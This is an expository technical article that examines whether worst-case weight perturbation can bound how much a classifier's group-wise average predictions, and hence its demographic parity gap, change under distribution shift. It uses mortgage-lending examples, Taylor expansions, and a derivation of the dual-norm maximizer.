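# Worst-case weight perturbation as a bound on the change in a model's average prediction

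## The question and the tools it needs

Worst-case weight perturbation estimates how far a machine-learning model's average output could move on data that differs from its training data. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets. The method uses only the model and its training data, so it requires no sample of the new data. It searches for the small change to the weights that moves the average output most, and treats the size of that movement as an upper bound on the change the new data could cause. *Chasing Fairness Under Distribution Shift* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) proposed this as a way to keep a model's treatment of different groups of people similar when it is used on a new population.

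Suppose a lender trains a model on mortgage applications from Louisiana and then uses it in New York County. In 2022 US mortgage records, according to *Privilege Scores* (2025), 44% of the Louisiana applicants had a debt-to-income ratio below 36%, against 56% in New York County. Suppose also that the model is very crude, giving every applicant below that line an approval score of 0.8 and everyone else 0.5. Its average score is then 0.632 in Louisiana and 0.668 in New York County. The average rises by 0.036 because the mix of applicants is different, even though any given applicant would get the same score in either place.

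With one input and known percentages, that is simple arithmetic. A real lender has many inputs and often doesn't know how the new applicants will differ. They may differ because of the model itself. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* that people seeking loans can change their features, or stop applying, in response to the lender's policy.

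Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021) ran a version of the lender's experiment in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*. They took about 1.1 million US mortgage applications from 2018, set aside eleven Northeastern states, and trained four types of classifier on the rest. Historical approval rates in the two regions were close (94.1% and 94.4% for White applicants, 85.7% and 86.4% for Black applicants), so the shift looks mild. The models differed far more than the regions. With the same training data, the ratio of Black to White approval rates was 0.25 under logistic regression and 0.95 under gradient boosting. Across all their datasets, which also covered poverty, banking and medical spending, they found that fairness "suffered a lot" under shift.

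### Average predictions and the parity gap

Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the score that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to an input $x$. The *average prediction* is the mean of that score over a population or a group:

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[f_\theta(x)].$$

The *source* is the data distribution the model was trained on (Louisiana), and the *target* is the one it will be used on (New York County). *Distribution shift* means any difference between them. For two groups of people, 0 and 1, the model's average predictions are $F^S_0$ and $F^S_1$ on the source and $F^T_0$ and $F^T_1$ on the target, all with the same weights.

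The *demographic parity gap* is the absolute difference between the two groups' average predictions, $D_S = |F^S_0 - F^S_1|$ on the source and $D_T = |F^T_0 - F^T_1|$ on the target. For example, lenders in New York State turned down 9.5% of White and 17.0% of Black applicants for conventional purchase mortgages in 2022, according to *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026), a gap of 7.5 percentage points. The Black applicants in those records also had lower incomes and larger loans relative to the value of the home. The parity gap does not account for such differences, or for who would repay.

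The averages have to be separate for each group because the overall mean can change when only the groups' shares of the population change. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, give the example of a model that approves 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group's share of the population rises from 0% to 100%, the overall approval rate falls from 80% to 40%. Each group's own rate stays the same, so the parity gap remains 40 points.

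What could make the gap itself grow? Split the target difference into the source difference and the two groups' movements:

$$F^T_0 - F^T_1 = (F^S_0 - F^S_1) + (F^T_0 - F^S_0) - (F^T_1 - F^S_1).$$

The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values, so

$$D_T \;\le\; D_S + \Delta_0 + \Delta_1, \qquad \Delta_a = |F^T_a - F^S_a|.$$

The target gap is at most the source gap plus each group's change in average prediction from source to target. This bound involves no approximation and holds for any model and any shift. Jiang and colleagues derive the same bound in slightly more steps, first bounding the difference between $D_T$ and $D_S$.

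The bound can be loose, though. Suppose the source averages are 0.62 and 0.58, a gap of 0.04. If the first group rises to 0.66 and the second falls to 0.55, the new gap is 0.11, which exactly equals the bound of 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.03. If both groups rise by 0.04, the gap stays at 0.04 but the bound is 0.12, because the inequality adds the sizes of the two shifts and ignores their direction. Jiang and colleagues accept this because they wanted conditions that are enough to keep the target gap small and that a developer can pursue without target data, rather than a tight bound.

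Closing the gap on the source therefore solves only part of the problem. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used US census data from one state to train a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They adjusted its decisions so that Black and White people there received positive predictions at equal rates, then tested it in the other states. Parity often failed to hold, and it was hard to predict whether accuracy or fairness would get better or worse. (Time mattered much less than place, as the parity gap hardly changed through 2018 for models trained on nationwide data from 2014.) With $D_S$ close to zero, any gap in the new state has to come from $\Delta_0$ and $\Delta_1$, which weight perturbation is supposed to bound.

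The theory in Jiang and colleagues concerns average *scores*, but their experiments measure the share of people in each group who get a positive *decision*. If every applicant's score in a group rises from 0.49 to 0.51 and the lender approves anything above 0.5, the average score rises by 0.02 and the approval rate goes from zero to 100%. The parity inequality holds for either kind of average, as long as both sides use the same kind. The method that follows needs scores, because on a finite dataset the approval rate stays constant under most tiny changes to the weights and jumps when an applicant's score crosses the threshold.

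### Weights, gradients and balls

The crude lending model has two weights if we write its score as $\sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_2 x)$. Here $x$ is 1 for a low-debt applicant and 0 for anyone else, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Setting $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2 \approx 1.386$ gives the scores of 0.5 and 0.8. The average prediction in Louisiana is then

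$$F(\theta) = 0.56\,\sigma(\theta_1) + 0.44\,\sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_2).$$

The *gradient* $g$ of $F$ is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Here it is about (0.210, 0.070), so raising $\theta_1$ by 0.01 lifts the average score by about 0.0021, and raising $\theta_2$ by the same amount lifts it by a third as much. The *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how the slopes themselves change as the weights move, or in other words the curvature of $F$. In this example all four of its entries are about −0.042. A *Taylor expansion* puts the two together to approximate $F$ after a small change $\varepsilon$ to the weights:

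$$F(\theta + \varepsilon) = F(\theta) + g^\top \varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon + \text{smaller terms}.$$

The term $g^\top \varepsilon$ is the first-order part, the sum of each weight's change times the slope of $F$ in that weight. Keeping only this term means treating $F$ as a tilted plane near $\theta$. This approximation accounts for most of the method's convenience and many of its problems.

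An $L_p$ norm measures the overall size of a change to many weights at once, so we can use it to define a "small" change. The $L_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any single weight. The *weight ball* of radius $\rho$ contains every change $\varepsilon$ whose norm is at most $\rho$.

With two weights, we can draw the balls on a plane, with the change in $\theta_1$ on one axis and the change in $\theta_2$ on the other. The $L_1$ ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, the $L_2$ ball is a disc, and the $L_\infty$ ball is a square with its sides parallel to the axes. For the same $\rho$, the diamond sits inside the disc and the disc inside the square. If $\rho = 0.1$ and both weights move equally, each can move by up to 0.05 in the diamond, about 0.071 in the disc, and 0.1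 in the square. The differences grow with the number of weights. With a million weights, the straight-line distance from the centre to a corner of the $L_\infty$ ball is a thousand times the radius of the $L_2$ ball.

The whole construction now fits on one line. For each group $a$, bound the unknown change in its average prediction by the largest change that any $\varepsilon$ in the weight ball produces on the source data:

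$$|F^T_a(\theta) - F^S_a(\theta)| \;\le\; \max_{\|\varepsilon\|_p \le \rho} |F^S_a(\theta+\varepsilon) - F^S_a(\theta)|.$$

Everything on the right-hand side can be computed, at least in principle, without target data. Unlike the parity inequality, which is a theorem about arbitrary shifts, this one depends on a claim by Jiang and colleagues that some change of weights can reproduce the effect of a data shift, and on that change being small enough to fit in the ball.

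A more direct option is to put the ball around the data. Chen and colleagues take the worst parity gap over all target distributions within a stated distance of the source. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) do something similar in *From Fragile to Certified*, using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. A lender can at least argue about whether such a radius is reasonable, because it refers to applicants and their features. It is much harder to judge how far apart New York and Louisiana are when the distance is measured in model weights.

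### Where the idea comes from

The construction joins two older lines of work. The first, robust optimization, replaces an unknown quantity with a set of possible values and prepares for the worst of them. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010) survey the field in *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization*. *A Composite Risk Measure Framework for Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2015) traces the approach to a 1973 paper by Soyster and warns that a very large set can make decisions too cautious to be useful. The second is *sharpness-aware minimization* (SAM), a training method that Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*. SAM finds the highest loss (the measure of error that training reduces) within a small ball around the weights and trains the model to lower it. Jiang and colleagues do the same with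 the average prediction. Before SAM, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, measured the highest loss in a small box around the weights to explain why some networks do worse on new data.

### The real change, the worst case and the estimate

Three quantities are easy to confuse. The *real change*, $|F^T_a(\theta) - F^S_a(\theta)|$, is how much a group's average prediction changes when the data shift. The *exact worst-case change* is the largest change in $F$ over the weight ball. The *first-order estimate* is what that maximum would be if $F$ were linear in the weights. It equals $\rho$ times the dual norm of the gradient $g$, which is the $L_q$ norm with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. For $p = 2$, the dual norm is the ordinary length of $g$.

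In the lending example the length of the gradient is about 0.222, and all three numbers are easy to work out for an $L_2$ ball:

| | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Real change, Louisiana to New York County | 0.0360 | 0.0360 |
| Exact worst-case change | 0.0225 | 0.0457 |
| First-order estimate | 0.0222 | 0.0444 |

With the smaller ball, a lender who trusted the method would have been wrong, because the real change is more than 1.5 times the supposed upper bound. Computing the worst case exactly would not have helped, because the ball is so small that even the exact worst case is less than the real change. Raising the Louisiana average by 0.036 through the weights alone requires a weight change of length about 0.17, which is the *required radius* for this shift.

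With the larger ball, the exact worst-case change is at least as large as the real change. The first-order estimate is too, but it is slightly below the exact worst case, so it is not an upper bound on the change possible inside the ball. It falls short because the Hessian is negative, which makes the model's average fall a little faster than the flat plane as the weights decrease. The gap is about 3% in this model, which has two weights and gentle curvature, but it is not guaranteed to stay that small in a large network.

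The lender could work out the bottom two rows before making any loans in New York, but the top row, and therefore the required radius, depends on the New York applicants.

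## Replacing an unknown data shift with a change of weights

The weight ball is useful only if some change of weights can reproduce the effect of the unknown shift. In *Weight Perturbation Can Help Fairness under Distribution Shift*, an earlier version of their paper, Jiang, Han and colleagues (2023) argue that such a change exists. They first describe the shift as a movement of individual data points, then replace that movement with a change of weights. Their argument does not limit how large the weight change has to be.

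### From a shift to moved data points

The source and the target are like two heaps of sand of equal mass. *Optimal transport* is the problem of reshaping one heap into the other with the least total work, where the work of moving a grain depends on how far it goes. The solution is a plan $\gamma^*(s,t)$, which gives the mass moved from each source point $s$ to each target point $t$.

Jiang and colleagues use this plan in Theorem 2.1 to write any shift as a *data perturbation*. For a pair $(s,t)$ drawn from the plan, adding $\delta = t - s$ to the source point $s$ gives $t$, so the perturbed source data have exactly the target distribution. If the cost is $\|s-t\|^p$, the plan also minimizes the average of $\|\delta\|^p$.

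This step is exact for a shift of any size. Any other pairing of source points with target points, even a random one, would also work, but the optimal plan keeps the moves short.

In the lending example, the plan that moves the fewest applicants takes 12% of them from $x=0$ to $x=1$ (low debt). Since 56% of the Louisiana applicants start at $x=0$, each of those has about a 21% chance of moving (0.12/0.56), and an applicant at $x=1$ has no chance. If all applicants instead had the same 12% chance of gaining 1, about 5% of them would end up at $x=2$, which doesn't exist. Rebuilding the target therefore requires knowing which applicants move as well as how often each value of $\delta$ occurs.

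Jiang and colleagues decided against training the model to withstand changes to the data, because they would have to perturb features and labels together. A sensible perturbation would also differ from one record to the next and depend on whether a feature is a number or a category, whereas a change of weights is the same for every record.

### From moved data to moved weights

Theorem 2.3 concerns the training loss $l(f_\theta(x), y)$, which compares the model's output with the true label $y$. Jiang and colleagues look for a weight change $\varepsilon$ that gives the same average loss on the original source data as the unchanged model has on the perturbed data. Leaving the labels aside for simplicity, they expand both sides to first order:

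$$\mathbb{E}\,[l(f_\theta(X+\delta),Y)] \approx R + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial l}{\partial f}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,\delta\right], \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[l(f_{\theta+\varepsilon}(X),Y)] \approx R + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial l}{\partial f}\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}\right]\varepsilon,$$

where $R$ is the average loss on the source. The two agree if

$$a^\top \varepsilon = c,$$

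where $a$ is the gradient of the source loss with respect to the weights, and $c$ is the expectation on the left, a single number. (The full version adds a term for changed labels to $c$. Jiang and colleagues write it with a derivative of $f$ with respect to the label, which is presumably a slip, since the model doesn't take the label as an input.)

So the proof requires solving one equation with as many unknowns as the model has weights. If $a$ is not zero, some weight change solves it, and adding any vector perpendicular to $a$ gives another solution. For a network with a million weights, the solutions can vary in 999,999 independent directions. The equation doesn't guarantee that any of these weight changes is small.

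The equation may not even have a solution, because training pushes the gradient $a$ toward zero. Jiang and colleagues define the trained weights as those that minimize the source loss. At an ordinary minimum the gradient is zero, so the equation becomes $0 = c$, which has no solution unless the shift has no first-order effect on the loss. Near the minimum $a$ is tiny, so $\varepsilon$ has to be enormous. This is partly a result of the linear approximation, since a large enough weight change can usually raise the loss to match a harder target. But if the target is easier than the source, no weight change can match it, because the source loss is already at its minimum.

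Another problem is that Jiang and colleagues prove the theorem for the loss but cite it to claim that some weight change reproduces the change in a group's average prediction. A weight change that reproduces the new average loss may not reproduce the new average prediction. Suppose a model scores everyone who will repay at 0.8 and everyone who will default at 0.2. Its cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome) is 0.223 for every applicant. If the share who will repay rises from 50% to 70%, the average loss stays at 0.223, but the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.62. Leaving the weights unchanged therefore matches the new average loss exactly but gives an average score that is 0.12 too low.

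We can fix this by replacing $l$ with the model's output, because the proof doesn't depend on $l$ measuring error. The gradient $a$ then becomes $g$, the gradient of the average prediction $F$, and training on the loss doesn't drive $g$ to zero. For example, if the model ends in a logistic function with a bias (a weight added to the total whatever the input), the derivative of $F$ with respect to that bias is the average of $f(1-f)$, which is always positive.

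For a model like that, we can show that a matching weight change exists without using a Taylor expansion. As the bias goes from very negative to very positive, the average prediction passes through every value between 0 and 1, so some value of the bias must reproduce the target average. But the same reasoning would match the average to any number between 0 and 1, whether or not a shift in the data could produce it. The lender therefore learns almost nothing about the shift from knowing that a matching weight change exists, and the useful information is in the size of that change.

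The lending model shows how much the sizes vary. Its average score has to rise by 0.036, so to first order the weight changes have to satisfy

$$0.2104\,\varepsilon_1 + 0.0704\,\varepsilon_2 = 0.036.$$

This equation is solved by raising $\theta_1$ by 0.171, raising $\theta_2$ by 0.511, or lowering $\theta_1$ by 1 and raising $\theta_2$ by 3.5. In the actual model, $\theta_1$ alone has to rise by 0.174, or $\theta_2$ alone by 0.62, so the linear equation is a good approximation for the smallest change and a fair one for the next. The change of (−1, 3.5) lowers the average from 0.632 to about 0.582 instead of raising it, because the model is far from linear over that distance.

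The expansion in the data also introduces errors. Jiang and colleagues justify it by saying that shifts are usually bounded, but a bounded shift can still be large. In the lending example, the applicants who move go from 0 to 1, and extending the slope at $x=0$ over that distance predicts that the average will rise by 0.042 instead of the actual 0.036.

One line of the proof also splits an expectation, replacing the average of (slope × movement) with (average slope) × (average movement). This is correct only if slope and movement are uncorrelated, and a transport plan generally moves different records different distances. For the lender, the split changes the prediction from 0.042 to 0.035, which is closer to the truth only because two errors partly cancel. If half the records move up by 0.1 and half move down by 0.1, the average movement is zero, so the split version always predicts no change,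 even though the average prediction changes whenever the slopes of the two halves differ. The theorem's statement keeps the expectation whole and doesn't depend on this line, so the line can be deleted.

### How large the weight change has to be

Let $\Delta = F^T(\theta) - F^S(\theta)$ be the real change in a group's average prediction, with its sign. To first order, a weight change reproduces it if $g^\top\varepsilon = \Delta$. Hölder's inequality bounds the left-hand side, using the dual norm of the gradient:

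$$|g^\top \varepsilon| \;\le\; \|g\|_q\,\|\varepsilon\|_p.$$

Any matching $\varepsilon$ must therefore have a norm of at least $|\Delta|/\|g\|_q$. For every non-zero $g$ some direction turns the inequality into an equality, so this minimum is attainable, and the required radius is

$$r \approx \frac{|\Delta|}{\|g\|_q}.$$

For the lender and an $L_2$ ball, this gives 0.036/0.222 ≈ 0.162, against 0.167 without the approximation.

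The first-order estimate of the worst case, $\rho\|g\|_q$, is at least the size of the real change, $|\Delta|$, exactly when $\rho$ is at least the first-order required radius, $|\Delta|/\|g\|_q$. The gradient converts between a radius and a change in average prediction, but it gives no information about the shift.

The lender is in much the same position when the worst case is solved exactly. The only difference is that the ball must then contain a weight change that moves the average by $|\Delta|$, either up or down. In the lending model, a change of length 0.159 is enough to lower the average by 0.036, but raising it by 0.036 takes a change of length 0.167. For a radius between these lengths, the bound holds even though no weight change in the ball reproduces the rise in New York.

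In practice, a developer has to choose $\rho$ without knowing $\Delta$. Jiang and colleagues tune it and found that the best value depended on the dataset and the strength of the shift. They acknowledge that one can't select the best settings without access to the target distribution. Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *FYC*, adapt the same weight-perturbation step to detectors of faked face images and use $\rho = 0.05$ for all four detectors they fine-tune.

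Jiang and colleagues suggest that a few target samples, or target inputs without labels, could help with tuning. This information can be much more useful for average predictions, because computing an average score doesn't require knowing who repaid. A lender with enough New York applications, and a record of each applicant's group, could run the model on them and measure $\Delta$ for each group directly, and would then have little need for the bound.

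### When a weight change does act like a shift

There is a better argument for the link than the one in Theorem 2.3, and it comes from looking inside a single layer. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, use it to explain why SAM, which perturbs weights, also makes image classifiers harder to fool with small changes to the image. Suppose a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. Changing the input by $\delta$, or the weights by a matrix $E$, gives

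$$W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta, \qquad (W+E)x = Wx + Ex.$$

The later layers receive only the result, so if $Ex = W\delta$, the two changes have exactly the same effect on the output. Zhang and colleagues offer this as intuition, but we can make it precise for a single non-zero input. The matrix $E = W\delta x^\top/\|x\|_2^2$ satisfies the equation, and its size is $\|W\delta\|_2/\|x\|_2$, which is at most $\|W\|\,\|\delta\|_2/\|x\|_2$, where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. So if the input moves by 1% of its length, the weights need to change by at most 1% of $\|W\|$, a kind of size limit that Theorem 2.3 does not give.

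Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, give a version for whole networks. For a model with a single output, it implies that one can match every movement of an input by up to $\gamma$ with a weight change of at most

$$\gamma \times \max_x \frac{\|\nabla_x f(x)\|}{\|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|},$$

where the maximum is over the dataset. The ratio compares how steeply the output responds to the input and to the weights. The proof uses a Taylor expansion, so it is safest to read this as a result about small movements.

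The catch is that each input may need its own weight change, and the weight ball applies one change to all of them at once. When can a single $E$ match a shift for every input? It has to satisfy $Ex = W\delta(x)$ throughout the data, so the movement, after multiplication by $W$, has to be a linear function of the input. Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, build their theory on the main case, in which $\delta = Ax$ for some fixed matrix $A$:

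$$W(x + Ax) = (W + WA)\,x.$$

Here the weight change $E = WA$ works for every input. For example, if inflation raises all reported incomes by 5%, the effect on the model is the same as raising every first-layer weight on income by 5%. If every input instead moves by the same fixed amount $\delta$, changing the layer's biases by $W\delta$ has the same effect.

The move from Louisiana to New York is not like this. Under the transport plan, about a fifth of the applicants at $x=0$ move and the rest stay. They look identical to the model, so any model, whatever its weights, gives them all the same score, and no change of weights can send some of them to 0.8 and leave the others at 0.5. It can match the average, but only by changing the scores of people whose scores the shift leaves alone. (One can represent a change in the mix of applicants directly by giving some source records more weight than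 others, as Taturyan and colleagues do.)

Random noise is a more favourable case. Petzka and colleagues show that a suitable random choice of $A$ scatters each input evenly in all directions, by up to a fraction $\kappa$ of its length. The average prediction on the scattered data is then an average of $F$ over random weight changes $WA$, so it can't be further from the starting value than the worst case. The exact worst-case change is therefore a true upper bound for this kind of shift, provided $\rho$ is at least $\kappa$ times the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $W$. I doubt many populations differ in this way, but measurement error might produce such a shift.

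What about shifts in which each record moves a little, in its own direction? The result of Yoo and Yoon does support a bound here, but a different one from the bound in Jiang and colleagues. If every record can need its own weight change, the safe procedure is to find the worst change for each record separately and then average. Jiang and colleagues average first and then find one worst change for the whole group. To first order the two quantities are

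$$\rho\;\mathbb{E}_x\|\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\|_q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho\;\|\mathbb{E}_x\nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)\|_q .$$

The first-order estimate on the right is never larger and can be much smaller, because gradients from different records can cancel.

This matters for reading the literature on the topic, since the theorems that connect weights to inputs tend to be about individual records. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, use the same layer structure to show that

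$$\|\nabla_x f\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|_2}\,\|\nabla_W f\|_2$$

for each input, where $W$ is the first layer. They then average the *squares* of the gradients over the training data, so nothing cancels. In two image classifiers that they trained many times with different settings, the averages for inputs and for weights were strongly correlated. Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, caution that the inequality alone doesn't explain that correlation, because the factor $\|W\|/\|x\|$ varies so much between models.

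Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown also point out that there is no principled reason to expect new data to slide the whole loss surface sideways without changing its shape, a picture that often accompanies these arguments. If $F$ shifted this way, a single $\varepsilon$ would satisfy $F^T(\theta) = F^S(\theta + \varepsilon)$ for all weights $\theta$, and a developer could reasonably keep $\rho$ fixed while the weights changed during training. Jiang and colleagues need a match only at the current weights, but they need a new one each time training changes the weights, and the required radius can differ each time.

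We can also start with a ball of weight changes and work out which data shifts it covers. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) do this in *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* for a simplified version of the networks behind image generators, which learn the direction in which data become more probable. They show that changing the weights has the same effect on the loss as multiplying the data density by $e^{-I(x)}$, where $I$ is a quadratic function of the data that depends on the weight change. A ball of weight changes therefore corresponds to one specific family of distributions. If the data follow a bell curve, every member of the family is also a bell curve, with a different centre and spread. A shift that adds a second cluster is then outside the family. So is any shift that puts data where the source has none, because multiplying zero by $e^{-I(x)}$ still gives zero. The result is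 for a particular loss and kind of network, so it doesn't carry over directly to a lender's classifier, but it shows how narrow the set of covered shifts can be.

### Two small models where the link breaks

The simplest case is a linear model, $f(x) = w^\top x$. If the group's mean input is $\mu$, its average prediction is $F = w^\top\mu$. The gradient of $F$ with respect to the weights is just $\mu$ and there is no curvature, so the exact worst-case change equals the first-order estimate:

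$$\max_{\|\varepsilon\|_p\le\rho}|\varepsilon^\top\mu| = \rho\,\|\mu\|_q .$$

The weights $w$ no longer appear in the expression. If the mean input shifts from $\mu$ to $\mu+\delta$, however, the average prediction changes by $w^\top\delta$, which does depend on the weights.

With one feature whose mean is 2 and a ball of radius 0.05, the worst-case change is 0.1 for every value of $w$. If the mean rises to 2.1, the average prediction changes by 0.1 when $w = 1$ and by 1.0 when $w = 10$, so the bound is exact for the first model and ten times too small for the second. Developers also often rescale their features to have a mean of zero. If a group's mean inputs are all zero, the worst-case change is zero, and no weight change of any size can reproduce the shift. Adding a bias makes a match possible, but the worst-case change is then $\rho$, whatever the other weights are.

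Linear scores are unbounded, so one might hope that a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1 would behave better. Consider $f(x) = \sigma(wx+b)$ with $b=0$, where $x$ is $+1$ for half the population and $-1$ for the other half. Because $\sigma(-w) = 1-\sigma(w)$, the average prediction is 0.5 for every $w$. The logistic function has the same slope at $w$ and $-w$, so the two components of the gradient are

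$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w} = \tfrac12\sigma'(w) - \tfrac12\sigma'(-w) = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial F}{\partial b} = \tfrac12\sigma'(w)+\tfrac12\sigma'(-w) = \sigma'(w).$$

The gradient norm is therefore $\sigma'(w) = \sigma(w)(1-\sigma(w))$, which is 0.197 at $w=1$ and 0.000045 at $w=10$. The model with the larger weight is more than 4,000 times as stable as the other, according to the first-order estimate.

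Now let the share of the population at $x=+1$ rise from 50% to 60%. The new average is $0.6\,\sigma(w) + 0.4\,(1-\sigma(w))$, so

$$\Delta = 0.2\,\sigma(w) - 0.1 .$$

This comes to 0.046 at $w=1$ and 0.100 at $w=10$. The model that looked far more stable changes more than twice as much.

| | $w=1$ | $w=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the gradient of $F$ | 0.197 | 0.000045 |
| Real change in $F$ | 0.046 | 0.100 |
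| Required radius ($L_2$), first order | 0.235 | about 2,200 |
| Required radius ($L_2$), exact | 0.234 | 6.1 |

At $w=1$ the first-order radius is accurate to within 1%. At $w=10$ it is several hundred times too large, because the linear approximation uses the slope at the original weights, which is almost flat, and the slope steepens as the weights change. The exact radius required at $w=10$ is still about 26 times the radius at $w=1$ for the same shift in the same population, so a radius of 0.3 would be enough for the first model but far too small for the second.

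The cause is saturation. At $w=10$ the scores are within 0.0001 of 0 or 1, where the logistic function is nearly flat, so small changes to the weights hardly affect them. Small changes to the inputs hardly affect them either, so the example is consistent with everything Ma and Ying proved. But the shift makes a large change to the inputs of 10% of the population. It moves them from $-1$ to $+1$, across the steep part of the curve, so their scores go from almost 0 to almost 1.

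## Solving the worst case to first order

Once the lender has chosen a norm and a radius $\rho$, the remaining job is to find the largest change in a group's average prediction over the weight ball. With two weights, a computer can simply try a fine grid of changes. With a million weights it can't, and no general formula exists for the exact maximum, because $F$ can curve differently in every direction. Jiang and colleagues therefore keep only the first-order part of the Taylor expansion,

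$$F(\theta+\varepsilon) - F(\theta) \approx g^\top\varepsilon,$$

and solve that easier problem exactly. They leave out the second-order term to save time. For a model with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries.

The bound concerns the absolute change in $F$, but the absolute value makes no difference to the maximum of the linear approximation $g^\top\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is in the ball, so is $-\varepsilon$, and switching between them only flips the sign of $g^\top\varepsilon$. The largest rise therefore equals the largest fall, and Jiang and colleagues look only for the rise. For $F$ itself, the two can differ slightly. In the lending model, with an $L_2$ ball of radius 0.1, the largest rise is 0.0218 and the largest fall is 0.0225, so even an exact search for the rise would slightly understate the worst case.

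### The maximum and where it lies

The task is now to maximize $g^\top\varepsilon$ over all $\varepsilon$ with $\|\varepsilon\|_p \le \rho$. Take $1 < p < \infty$, let $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and suppose that $g$ is not zero. The proof starts from Young's inequality: for non-negative numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$ab \le \frac{a^p}{p} + \frac{b^q}{q},$$

with equality exactly when $a^p = b^q$. Apply it to each weight $i$ with $a = |\varepsilon_i|/\|\varepsilon\|_p$ and $b = |g_i|/\|g\|_q$, and add up the results:

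$$\frac{\sum_i |g_i||\varepsilon_i|}{\|g\|_q\,\|\varepsilon\|_p} \;\le\; \frac1p\,\frac{\sum_i|\varepsilon_i|^p}{\|\varepsilon\|_p^p} + \frac1q\,\frac{\sum_i|g_i|^q}{\|g\|_q^q} \;=\; \frac1p+\frac1q \;=\; 1.$$

This is Hölder's inequality. For any weight change in the ball it gives

$$g^\top\varepsilon \;\le\; \sum_i|g_i||\varepsilon_i| \;\le\; \|g\|_q\,\|\varepsilon\|_p \;\le\; \rho\,\|g\|_q .$$

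So no change in the ball can raise the linearized average by more than $\rho\|g\|_q$. To find a change that achieves this, turn every step of the chain into an equality. Each $\varepsilon_i$ must have the same sign as $g_i$, so that no term is negative. The change must use the whole radius, so $\|\varepsilon\|_p = \rho$. And Young's inequality must be an equality for every weight, which requires

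$$\frac{|\varepsilon_i|^p}{\rho^p} = \frac{|g_i|^q}{\|g\|_q^q}.$$

One can think of $\rho^p$ as a budget that the weights share, because the $|\varepsilon_i|^p$ add up to it. Each weight gets the same fraction of the budget as it contributes to $\sum_i |g_i|^q$. Taking the $p$-th root, and using the fact that $q/p = q-1$, gives the maximizer:

$$\varepsilon^* = \rho\,\operatorname{sign}(g)\,\frac{|g|^{q-1}}{\left(\|g\|_q^q\right)^{1/p}},$$

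where the sign, absolute value and power apply to each entry separately. Jiang and colleagues use this formula for each group. Substituting it back confirms the value of the maximum:

$$g^\top\varepsilon^* = \rho\,\frac{\sum_i|g_i|^q}{(\|g\|_q^q)^{1/p}} = \rho\left(\|g\|_q^q\right)^{1-1/p} = \rho\,\|g\|_q .$$

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025) use this step in their training method, *SASSHA*, and write that it "exactly solves the dual norm problem". That is correct for $g^\top\varepsilon$, but it doesn't make $\rho\|g\|_q$ the exact worst case for $F$.

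If $g$ is zero, the formula becomes 0/0. The first-order estimate is then zero for every $\varepsilon$ in the ball, so all of them are equally good. If $g is tiny but not zero, the formula still returns a change of full size $\rho$, because $\varepsilon^*$ depends only on the direction of $g$. In the saturated model with $w=10$, for example, the gradient has length 0.000045, but the weight change is as large as the one for $w=1$.

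### One gradient, several norms

Suppose $g = (0.3, -0.4)$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The average prediction rises if the first weight increases or the second decreases, and it is a little more sensitive to the second.

| $p$ | $q$ | $\varepsilon^*$ | First-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∞ | (0, −0.1) | 0.04 |
| 1.1 | 11 | (0.0054, −0.0963) | 0.0402 |
| 2 | 2 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10/9 | (0.0917, −0.0947) | 0.0654 |
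| ∞ | 1 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.07 |

For $p=2$, the exponent $q-1$ is 1, so $\varepsilon^* = \rho\,g/\|g\|_2$, which is the gradient rescaled to length $\rho$. Here the gradient has length 0.5 and $\rho = 0.1$, so the formula multiplies the gradient by 0.2. The second weight accounts for 64% of the squared length of both the gradient and the change.

As $p$ goes to infinity, $q$ goes to 1 and the exponent $q-1$ goes to zero. Any non-zero slope raised to the power zero is 1, and the denominator also tends to 1, so

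$$\varepsilon^* = \rho\,\operatorname{sign}(g).$$

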